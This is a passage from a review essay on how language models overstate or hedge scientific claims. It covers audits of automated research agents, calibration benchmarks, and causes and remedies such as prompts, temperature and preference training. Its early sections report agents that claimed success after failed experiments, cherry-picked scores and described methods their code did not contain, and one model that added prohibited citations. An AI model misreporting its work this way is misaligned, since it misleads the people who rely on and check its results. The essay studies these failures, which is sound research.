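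*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, gives the plainest examples of overstatement. The coding agent Claude Code described its work as "the first ever paper" in a field or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the results. The agents also reported success after experiments had clearly failed, partly because they judged the results from report files written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. Similarly, when a model repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences, it could not restore a hedge that an earlier version had lost.

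Four attempts without a human comparison can't show whether models overstate more than people do, and human authors in machine learning also like to claim that their work is the first of its kind.

### The audit of 75 papers

The largest audit here with detailed results is by Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*. They ran five automated systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne, on five problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between clouds. Each system wrote 15 papers, and all five used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit made four checks, and the table gives the failures for ScientistOne and the total for the other four systems.

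| Check | What counts as a failure | Other four systems | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Running the code again gives a different score | 18 of 48 papers | 0 of 12 papers |
| Rules | The code breaks the rules of the task | 11 of 60 papers | 0 of 15 papers |
| References | No matching publication exists | 66 of 778 references | 0 of 337 references |
| Method | The paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm from the code | 35 of 60 papers | 1 of 15 papers |

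One of the other systems, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, was poorly suited to these problems and accounts for 10 of the 11 broken rules and 10 of the 35 mismatched methods. Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of comparisons on those two checks. The remaining three systems still described the wrong algorithm in 25 of 45 papers.

None of the four checks measures how strongly a paper states its conclusions, and a paper can fail one without exaggerating. AutoResearchClaw, for example, failed the score check seven times because of missing helper files, a modified scoring program and random variation between runs.

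AI Scientist-v2 also failed the score check seven times, and in four of those cases it had taken the score from a side experiment. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different version of the program, so the mistake is somewhere between inventing evidence and overstating it. Meng and colleagues call this pattern cherry-picking, but in one of the four cases the paper reported a score 4.7% below the true one, so some of these errors may come from confusion about which number to use.

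The mismatches between method and code look more like boasting. One system's papers typically failed this check because they described a more sophisticated procedure than the code contained. ScientistOne's only failure was a paper that described its method as "LLM-guided evolutionary search", although its program followed fixed rules and never called a language model. The description made the work sound more impressive, but it was false, so changing "shows" to "suggests" would not have corrected it.

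The evidence on claim strength comes from a separate automated review of the papers, also run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewer gave ScientistOne's three papers on one problem overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. According to Meng and colleagues, the papers it rejected contained exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which ScientistOne's own claim checker had missed. Accepted papers made restrained claims from the same data.

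If this is right, the same system can state similar results much more strongly in one run than in another. But Meng and colleagues do not report how many papers had such phrases, and no person rated them. They list checking conclusions as one of the open problems.

The audit also gives reason not to blame every fault on the language model. All five systems used the same model, yet 3 of AutoResearchClaw's 15 papers matched their code, compared with 14 of ScientistOne's. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent had no access to the program's logic, so it had to guess how the method worked.

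### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. TheSubmitted papers' original authors graded the results, and they were better judges than an automated reviewer. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

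These rejections alone don't show that the agents overstated their findings. The main weakness that Kirgis and colleagues report is the lack of progress, and a paper can fail to answer its question while describing its results modestly. The agents may still have overstated their findings, because *Beyond fabrication* cites the work among case studies that point to selective reporting rather than fabrication, and selective reporting can make real results look stronger than they are.

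### How well models judge evidence

A model could also overstate a result because it misjudges the evidence before writing. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from published biological data. It has 96,000 training episodes and 6,000 test episodes, divided equally among drug effects on cancer cells, genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

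Each episode has a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some barely relevant, but never the result of the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly. It then gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The hypotheses are chosen so that half are true.

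| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.5 |
| Error (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.25 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if half the hypotheses were true and a model gave 0.2 to every true one and 0.1 to every false one, its AUROC would be perfect, but its Brier score would be (0.64 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

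Igoe and colleagues describe the two models' Brier scores as comparable to what a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate of 50%. That is generous, because that forecaster would score 0.25 and both models' 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above that (lower is better). Scores also differed greatly between fields. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.20 on the genetic links, clearly better than always forecasting 50%, but 0.34 on the drug effects.

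The researchers call both models underconfident, by which they mean that the stated probabilities were too low on average, not that they were too close to 50%. The design of the test may be one reason. The original data are unbalanced, and if most hypotheses of this kind are false in ordinary research, a sceptical model would be sensible in a laboratory but still lose points here. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but their rankings worse, so the starting assumption doesn't seem to explain everything.

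### How much one result changes the answer

EDB-Bio also measures how far each new result moves the stated probability. The measure compares the odds that the hypothesis is true before and after the result:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(new odds ÷ old odds)

The unit for weight of evidence is the deciban. Suppose a model raises its probability from 20% to 50% after seeing one result. The odds go from 0.25 to 1, so the model has treated the result as having a likelihood ratio of 4. The weight is 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 decibans.

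Igoe and colleagues checked whether such updates are the right size by comparing them with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the comparison as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size on average and below 1 when they are too large. If the slope were 0.5, an update of 6 decibans should have been only 3, and the model should have moved from 20% to about 33%. The slopes ranged from 0.13 to 0.89, so every model they tested made updates that were too large on average. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between those extremes.

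The measure probably exaggerates this overreaction. The models' answers are partly random, so a stated probability can change between two queries even if the new result is irrelevant. The calculation counts that random change as a response to the evidence, which pushes the slope towards zero. The size of this error is unknown for the two frontier models.

Although Claude Opus 5's individual updates were often too large, after all 16 results it had moved towards the correct answer by an average of only 1.4 decibans, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%. This is probably because many of its updates went in the wrong direction and cancelled out the good ones. On the drug data, it also gave too much weight to general summaries compared with more specific measurements, according to experts' ranking of the evidence.

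### Why stated probabilities don't predict the prose

An underconfident model could overstate results as easily as it could hedge them too much. Suppose it gives each hypothesis in a group a 10% probability of being true, and 30% of them are true. Because it underestimates how likely the hypotheses are to be true, it is too sure that they are false. If it then wrote that "the drug does not affect this gene", its low probability would have led it to overstate the result.

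The oversized updates could also lead to strong wording, since a model that overreacts to a single experiment might write "shows" when "suggests" would be more accurate. EDB-Bio therefore gives reasons to expect both cautious and exaggerated prose, but it can't show which would be more common because it asked the models only for probabilities.

EDB-Bio also differs from writing up results because it asks the model to predict the result of an experiment it hasn't seen, rather than describe one that has already taken place. A model could rate a drug as unlikely to work in general and still correctly write that patients on it relapsed less often in a particular study.

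A model's prose also follows the conventions of its genre. A model may write "we demonstrate" because it has learned that phrase from machine-learning abstracts, even if it would give the claim a 35% probability when asked. The studies of question answering make this plausible, since GPT-5's unprompted wording carried no information about whether its answers were right. A model might also give a claim a 95% probability and still surround it with disclaimers because it expects a hostile reviewer.

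GPT-5.4 is good at choosing IPCC terms for given estimates, but it could still produce either mismatch when writing a results section, because users who request one don't ask it to convert estimates into those terms.

A simple addition to EDB-Bio would test the connection. After showing a model the evidence, researchers could ask it how probable the hypothesis is and, in a separate query, ask for a sentence reporting what the evidence shows about the hypothesis. They could then check whether the verbs get stronger as the probabilities rise. They should also compare the verbs with the weight of the evidence, since "suggests" describes how well the evidence supports a hypothesis rather than how probable the hypothesis is.

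### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether models overstate their results more than people do, both have to write up the same results, and the judges have to know what the results support. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect finished but unpublished studies from several fields, including some with weak, mixed and negative results.
2. For each study, they prepare a file with the methods, data and analyses but no conclusions.
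3. Scientists who did not take part in the study and several language models each write a results section and an abstract from the same file, with the same instructions and word limit.
4. Experts read the file first and write down the strongest conclusion it supports. They then rate every claim in every text as too weak, about right or too strong, separately for certainty, scope and cause, without knowing who wrote it.
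5. Claims about experiments that are not in the file go into a separate count of invented evidence.

The human writers should not be the scientists who ran the study, because they would know things that the models don't. This made it hard to judge the original authors' caveats in Liao and colleagues' comparison. Several people should rate each text, since people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. At the end, the raters should guess whether a person or a model wrote each text. If they usually guess right, their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

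Some files should come in two versions with the same numbers but different study designs. In one version of the drug study, doctors chose who took the drug, and in the other, the researchers assigned it at random. "The drug lowered relapse in these patients" would be too strong for the first version and could be about right for the second. A writer who used the same sentence for both would be ignoring the difference in evidence, even if the average strength of their claims looked appropriate.

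Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that blind judging is practical. They submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI systems, but not which ones. One of the three averaged 6.33, high enough that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the researchers had not withdrawn it as planned.

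That was a test of whole papers, and no person had written up the same experiments, so it doesn't show whether the system described its results more strongly than a human author would have. The successful paper also reported a negative result, at a workshop that had asked for negative results. A venue that rewards impressive improvements would put more pressure on a writer to exaggerate, so the experiment should have people and models write for the same specified venue.

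## What pushes a model to strengthen or weaken a claim?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models strengthen or weaken claims, from the wording of the prompt to the way companies train the models. The best way to test a cause is to change it and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this for the user's request and for the random choice of words, but the evidence on beliefs and training is mostly indirect.

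### The request

The conflicting results came from different requests. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases and news sentences, while Liao and colleagues found the most qualifications when they asked for revisions that would satisfy reviewers. Both studies gave the same texts to the same models with different prompts, so they provide causal evidence that the request matters. News prompts increased the stated certainty of findings more often than paraphrasing prompts did, and GPT-6 Astra retracted almost nothing until a prompt asked it to do more than polish.

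The request explains part of the conflict, but it doesn't fully account for the results from GPT-5.4, the only model in both studies. GPT-5.4 leaned towards caution even when writing as a journalist, and it softened 20% of the authors' claims when the prompt mentioned peer review. The studies used different texts and measures, so they don't show which request made it more cautious. They do show that a request for news is not enough to make every model sound more certain.

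The same request can also affect successive models differently. GPT-4o added unsupported qualifications only when prompted to address a reviewer's likely concerns, but models from GPT-5.5 on also added them when asked for text that would hold up under peer review. The prompt therefore triggers the behaviour, but something about the newer models makes them respond more strongly. Differences in reasoning effort can't fully explain this, because Liao and colleagues used the same high setting for every version from GPT-5.1 to Astra, and the qualifications still increased.

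### The model

The peer-review experiment suggested that OpenAI's recent models are more cautious with scientific claims than Anthropic's. The news rewrites also suggest this, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini weakened more findings than they strengthened, while all three Claude models did the opposite. The two studies used different texts, prompts and model judges, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain both results. But the difference doesn't extend to radiology.

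When Belem and colleagues read the news rewrites, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had adopted the style of science journalism, writing "Scientists have" and using strong verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the paper's own voice ("We find") and its verbs, which left less room for the certainty to change. Some of the difference between models may come from how fully they take on the role in the prompt. That would explain why GPT-5.4 nano changed fewer findings, but not why the full GPT-5.4 weakened so many.

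Models also differ in how they respond to criticism. In the three rounds of self-review, the GPT models withdrew many claims and Claude Opus 5.5 withdrew few. But in later rounds, Claude added material that wasn't in the original, including citations to model designs published after the paper, even though the prompt prohibited new citations. A low retraction rate therefore doesn't prove that a model handled the criticism well.

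These comparisons show that models differ, but not why. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ in training text, size, later training and default settings, and none of these experiments changed just one of those factors.

### The model's own beliefs

Belem and colleagues conclude that a model's belief in a finding doesn't by itself explain whether the model strengthens or weakens the claim. They asked models about the scientific findings, combined each model's stance and certainty into one score for how far it supported or opposed the claim, and compared the scores with the changes in the rewrites. If models strengthened the findings they accept and weakened those they doubt, the correlation would be clearly positive. It was about −0.1 (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relationship).

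This is good evidence that belief isn't the main cause for ordinary findings, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Findings that already sound certain can't be strengthened much. If models also tend to believe those findings, this limit would lower the correlation and could hide a modest effect of belief.

Belief seems to matter when a model strongly rejects a claim, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised such claims much less faithfully in Zahraei and colleagues' experiment. The null result is compatible with this because it was based on findings from published papers, which probably included few that a model would reject outright. Belief may distort summaries of claims that a model finds unacceptable but have little effect on summaries of ordinary findings about sleep or diabetes.

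### Random sampling

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and choosing one. In the main experiments by Belem and colleagues, the models chose at random, picking more likely words more often and never picking the least likely ones. A model could therefore leave out a "may" by chance.

To test whether random word choice causes the changes in certainty, the researchers repeated the experiments with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. The number of changes increased by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, with the largest increase for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the additional changes made the text more certain. Because only the method of choosing words had changed, this is causal evidence that sampling doesn't produce the distortion. Earlier studies had found that making word choice less random reduces other kinds of distortion,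 so the result is somewhat surprising.

Greedy decoding may exaggerate a model's tendency to assert things, because there are many ways to hedge but often only one obvious way to make a plain assertion. Suppose that after "The drug", a model gives "lowers" a probability of 40%, "may" 25%, "could" 20% and "might" 15%. Random sampling would produce a hedge 60% of the time. Greedy decoding would always choose "lowers", even though the hedges are more probable in total. The size of the effect would depend on how often such cases occur.

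### Learned genre conventions

Models learn from text in which different genres state claims differently. Journalists often leave out a paper's hedges, radiologists have customary phrases for degrees of doubt, and academics expect one another to hedge. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may learn these habits and apply them regardless of how certain the source is. On this view, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned "consistent with" into "confirmed" because it has learned to write news that way.

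The same idea could apply to defensive writing. Peer-reviewed papers contain sentences that authors added to satisfy reviewers, so a model asked to prepare a paper for review might add similar ones. But older GPT models probably also learned from many published papers and rarely added such sentences, so genre alone can't easily explain why the habit became so much stronger in GPT-5.5 and Astra.

The news rewrites give the hypothesis some circumstantial support, because some models clearly borrowed phrases from journalism. But the models changed how certain a claim sounded more often than journalists did. They may have learned an exaggerated version of the style, or something else may have caused the extra changes.

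These experiments don't test the hypothesis directly, because they changed the prompt and not what the model had learned. A direct test would train copies of a small model on text containing different amounts of science news, then give every copy the same findings to rewrite. If genre conventions are the cause, the copies trained on more science news should strengthen more findings in the news task.

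An easier test could use Hyland's finding that research articles contain more hedges than textbooks. Researchers could ask a model to restate the same finding for an article, a textbook and a newspaper, then check whether the versions differ in certainty as human writing in those genres does. This would show whether the model imitates genres, but not whether it learned to do so in pretraining.

### Preference training

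Companies usually train a chatbot by first pretraining a base model on a large body of text, then using supervised fine-tuning to teach it to follow instructions with example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If these people dislike hedged answers, RLHF could teach the chatbot to avoid hedging.

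In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave models available in 2023 multiple-choice questions, usually with a request to express certainty or doubt. In the GPT-3 family, the base and fine-tuned models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the model trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 followed broadly the same pattern, although the smallest chat version still expressed doubt more often. Comparing training stages within one family removes many of the differences between companies, but the Llama comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning because the chat models had gone through both.

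The researchers also tested a public reward model on replies to questions about capital cities. On average, plain replies scored 4.03, replies with boosters such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and replies with hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. A chatbot trained to maximise these scores would learn to leave out both boosters and hedges, but especially hedges.

The human choices used to train the reward model showed a much weaker tendency against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so people didn't favour emphatic certainty. But removing a hedge can make an answer sound certain even without a booster. In a separate experiment, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty.

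People may have rejected some hedged answers because the answers were worse, so their choices don't prove that they dislike hedges as such. In the multiple-choice test, only 32% of the models' answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. Someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject many hedged answers. The reward model is better evidence of a penalty on the wording itself, because the researchers compared stock phrases on one kind of simple question.

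It is also unclear whether a result about answering questions applies to rewriting. When a chatbot answers a question, a hedge signals that the answer may be wrong, and the user would usually prefer a definite answer if it is right. In a rewrite, the hedge comes from the source, so removing it changes the content. People who compare a rewrite with its source might prefer the version that keeps "may", while people who read only the rewrite might prefer the more fluent one. One of the four sets of human choices involved summaries, but Zhou and colleagues combine all four in their main figures.

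A general penalty on hedging also can't explain why GPT-5.4 weakened scientific findings or why Astra retracts claims. OpenAI may now reward different behaviour, or the penalty may have mainly affected answers to questions. The 2024 results make preference training a plausible cause of overconfidence in older chatbots, but they don't show why the models of 2026 strengthen or weaken claims.

### What AI reviewers and human readers reward

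Training could also encourage too much qualification. If a company trained a model on the scores AI reviewers gave its revisions, the model would learn to do whatever raised those scores. Liao and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score the rewritten paragraphs from 1 to 10. They compared scores for the paragraphs each writing model had polished and those it had revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. In a second test, Grok 4.7 deleted only the unsupported qualifications from the revisions, and the same reviewers scored them again.

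| Writer | Overall score: revised minus polished | Soundness: revised minus polished | Overall score after deleting qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.29 | +1.49 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.99 | +1.20 | −0.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1.22 | +1.84 | −0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.69 | +0.67 | −0.61 |

Across all 144 revisions in the second test, deleting the qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.82. This is better evidence than the first comparison, in which the polished and revised paragraphs differed in many other ways. But deletion also shortened the text by about a fifth. The score fell by 0.41 when Grok removed less than 15% of the words and by 1.24 when it removed more than 23%, so some of the drop may reflect lost content. Deleting the same number of words from other sentences would have shown how much of the drop this explains.

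The AI reviewers complained of excessive caution about five times as often in Astra's revisions as in its polished paragraphs, but they complained of overclaiming less than half as often. Even when reviewers called the GPT revisions too cautious, they gave them average scores of 6.5 to 6.8, compared with 5.7 to 5.8 for the polished versions.

The instructions probably explain some of the preference for qualifications. Each reviewer saw a single paragraph and had to judge whether its claims matched the evidence in it. A claim supported by a table elsewhere in the paper would look unsupported, and narrowing it would raise the score. The preference might be weaker if the reviewers saw whole papers.

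AI reviewers rated Astra's revisions as clearer than its polished text, but human readers found them harder to read. Four PhD students in computer science read polished and revised versions of 20 paragraphs, with each student seeing only one version of each paragraph. On a seven-point scale, ease of reading fell from 5.75 for the polished versions to 5.05 for the revised ones, and effort rose from 2.55 to 3.60. The students also thought the authors sounded less certain in the revised versions, rating their certainty 3.38 out of 5 on average, down from 4.35.

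The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether the qualifications interfered with understanding. They also didn't rate soundness or overall quality, so human reviewers might give the revisions higher scores too, even if they found them tiring to read.

### When AI reviewers penalise hedges

Another study of AI reviewers seems to contradict these results. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident version and a hedged version of each of 504 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude was told to keep the scientific content the same. Six other models then reviewed the versions separately.

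| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

All six models preferred the confident versions. This preference could affect which papers are accepted, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.0% of the papers above the acceptance threshold only when they were worded confidently and 2.8% only when they were hedged.

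Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but their results are more consistent with a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored hedged versions of papers significantly lower than the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored confident versions significantly higher. The researchers also tested three of the reviewers on versions in which they had edited hedges and boosters (words that express certainty) separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores, while removing boosters had a significant effect only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

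The hedged versions were also far from typical, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. The confident versions had 0.8. Some of the hedges arguably changed the content. For example, the researchers wrote in their own introduction that their method changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. In the hedged version, this became "while seeking to preserve" it, which leaves open whether the method succeeded. A human reviewer might reasonably give a lower score to a paper with this much doubt about its methods.

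The two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of caution. Liao and colleagues mostly deleted whole statements about what the evidence doesn't show, or phrases that limited a claim to the settings tested. In the other study, Claude Opus 5 added words like "appears" and "tend" throughout entire papers. An AI reviewer may treat an explicit limit as a sign of careful work and constant hedging as a sign of weak results. The studies also used different reviewer models, which saw paragraphs in one study and papers in the other. Adding both kinds of caution to the same papers, then giving them to the same reviewers, would show which difference matters.

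If AI reviewers' scores depend on the type of caution, training a model on those scores would encourage firm sentences followed by explicit disclaimers. Astra's writing partly resembles this, since most of its added qualifications are about what the results don't show. But this is speculation. Both studies provide causal evidence about how wording affects the scores, but neither shows that a company trained a model on them. Liao and colleagues say they can't tell which aspects of training lead to defensive writing.

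### An experiment on one model's training

The most useful experiment would have successive checkpoints of one model (copies saved at different points in its training) paraphrase the same findings, rewrite them as news, polish them and revise them for peer review. The researchers would measure both strengthening and softening, and use the same decoding method throughout. Each of the remaining causes should produce the change at a different point in training.

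| Proposed cause | What the checkpoints should show |
|---|---|
| Genre conventions | The base model already favours more certain wording in news |
| Preference training | Hedges begin to disappear when RLHF starts |
| Rewards from AI reviewers | Unsupported qualifications increase once training uses reviewers' scores |

Base models often don't follow instructions, which makes the first row hard to test. Researchers could give them a few example rewrites, but a base model might copy the certainty of the examples. A better method is to write two versions of each rewrite that differ only in a hedge, such as "the drug lowers relapse" and "the drug may lower relapse". Researchers can then compare the probabilities each checkpoint gives the two versions after the same source text. This works for every checkpoint because the model doesn't have to follow an instruction.

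The timing would still not prove the cause, because each stage of training changes many things at once. If hedges began to disappear during RLHF, researchers could return to the last checkpoint before RLHF and train two copies. One would be trained on the original human choices between answers, and the other on a version of that data in which hedged and plain answers were chosen equally often. If only the first copy dropped hedges from its rewrites, the preference for plain answers would be the cause. For a model like Astra, only OpenAI has the checkpoints to run this experiment.

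## Can prompts or training keep claims in line with the evidence?

A remedy can work even if nobody knows why models change the strength of claims. Users can add an instruction to the prompt or change a setting, and developers can change a model's training or add a program that checks its output. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly on single sentences or quiz-style questions, but have only proposed others.

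### Instructions in the prompt

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average share of paraphrases that changed a finding's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. For news rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

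Only the instruction about certainty stopped models from strengthening findings more often than they weakened them. The instructions about meaning and hallucination lowered the share of strengthened paraphrases from 26.7% to 24.6%, which was still 1.4 times the share of weakened ones. Adding the instruction about certainty lowered the share of strengthened paraphrases to 19.4%, slightly below the 20.7% that were weakened. In the news task, the ratio of strengthened to weakened findings also fell to about 1 or below.

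Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting rebalances errors rather than preventing them. That seems too pessimistic, since the news rewrites had about a third fewer changes. But about 40% of rewrites still differ in certainty from their source.

Some of that 40% is probably error by the model judge. In an early test, it marked 13 of 100 equally certain pairs as changed. If it made errors at the same rate here and caught every real change, the share of paraphrases that really changed certainty fell from about 43% to 31%. The paraphrasing prompt also banned copying phrases, which makes it harder to preserve certainty. Removing that rule might help as much as adding a new one, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't test the instruction about certainty by itself or on radiology reports.

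A general request for accuracy can make summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had them.

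| Model | Plain request | Work step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The average hides large differences between models. DeepSeek's count almost doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have backfired, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind, but they acknowledge that this is untested. Most readers of a paper that says a drug "lowered" relapse wouldn't see "the drug lowers relapse" as inaccurate, so the prompt is unlikely to make a model keep the past tense. That could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made most models worse.

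The closest equivalent in Belem and colleagues' study, the prompt "Do not hallucinate", also did little to correct the bias towards certainty. It seems that an instruction must name the feature the model should preserve. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra instead added doubts and withdrew claims.

To limit overgeneralization, Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers add a hidden instruction telling models to report results in the past tense. They haven't tested it, and it would improve scores on their measure almost automatically, because the measure counts present-tense results as generalized. It would also lead models to misreport the 20 abstracts whose authors did generalize. An instruction to keep the source's tense and say who was studied would avoid that problem.

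### Does a lower temperature help?

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend temperature 0 for important summaries, but Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding distorted certainty more often.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries were 76% less likely to contain generalized conclusions at temperature 0 than at 0.7, meaning that the odds were 76% lower. If 60% of summaries contained such conclusions at 0.7, about 26% would at temperature 0, which is still a large improvement.

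The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an abstract | Paraphrase one sentence or rewrite it as news |
| What counts as a change | At least one result is generic, in the present tense or a recommendation | The sentence sounds more or less certain than its source |
| Settings compared | Temperature 0 and 0.7 | Temperature 0 and 1, with the least likely words excluded at 1 |
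| Effect of temperature 0 | Fewer generalized conclusions | 9% to 20% more changes, mostly towards certainty |

The two comparisons also used different sets of models. Only Llama 3.3 70B could have been in both, and it had the largest increase in distortion under greedy decoding in Belem and colleagues' experiment.

Both results could be right, because randomness affects the measures differently. Suppose a summary reports four results, and the model has an 85% chance of choosing the past tense for each. With random sampling, the chance that at least one result is in the present tense is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, and a single one makes the whole summary count as generalized. Greedy decoding would choose the past tense all four times. But greedy decoding can also remove hedges, because when several hedging words share the probability, a plain verb can be the most likely single word.

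On this account, a lower temperature helps with scope only if the model already prefers the source's tense. At a low temperature, a model that prefers the present tense would generalize every time. Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to lower the temperature therefore shouldn't be applied to hedges, and even for scope it needs testing on each model. The clearest test would score the same outputs for both certainty and scope at several temperatures. Many chatbot websites also don't let users change the temperature.

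### Matching a hedge to a level of confidence

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) have a program, instead of the model, choose the hedges in answers to questions. Readers disagree about what a hedge means, so the researchers represent each hedge as a range of confidence values instead of a single number. They use a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β makes the curve narrower, which represents closer agreement among readers.

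To build their list of hedges, the researchers had a model put each expression into statements that nobody could check. Three small models then rated how confident the statements sounded, and the researchers fitted a curve to the ratings. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the method would revise the answer "The drug lowers relapse."

1. The model answers the question 20 times. Sixteen answers say that the drug lowers relapse and four say that it doesn't, so α is 16, β is 4 and the mean confidence is 0.80.
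2. Earlier questions with known answers show that the model is right less often than this confidence implies. The program therefore adjusts the mean with a formula fitted to those questions: log-odds of new mean = w × log-odds of old mean + b. If w is 1 and b is −0.98, the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The sum α + β stays at 20, so α becomes 12 and β becomes 8.
3. The program searches the list for hedges with similar curves. "Probably" has α = 13 and β = 8, which gives a mean of 0.62 and about the right width. "I suspect" has α = 3 and β = 2, so its mean is exactly 0.60, but readers disagree about it much more. "Probably" is the better match overall.
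4. Another model receives the original answer and the five closest hedges, and writes "The drug probably lowers relapse."

Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of questions. When they measured confidence by repeated answers, as in the example, the method reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on held-out questions from the same set. Calibration error is the gap between how confident the answers sound and how often they are right. The method also did better than telling the models to hedge.

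The evidence for these gains may be partly circular, because the three models that rated the hedges for the list also judged the finished answers. A hedge that those models misread would be wrong in the list but still look right in the evaluation. The researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but the human ratings came from sentences on which people mostly agreed.

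The method also expresses the answering model's confidence, whereas a summary should express the source's. If a paper says that a drug "may" lower relapse and the model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, the program could replace "may" with something much stronger. For summaries, it would make more sense to take the target confidence from the source's hedge and search for an expression that readers interpret the same way, though Yeh and colleagues don't test this.

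### Making the claim less specific

A writer who is unsure of a claim can also replace it with a weaker one that needs no hedge. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme automate this in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. In their example, a model asked for the largest city in the United States most often answers "Los Angeles", but sometimes "New York" or "Chicago". Their program groups the answers by meaning, starts with the most common one and adds the others in order of similarity. For each set, a model writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest. "A coastal city" covers Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago. New York has the largest population, so this claim is true even though the model's most common answer is wrong.

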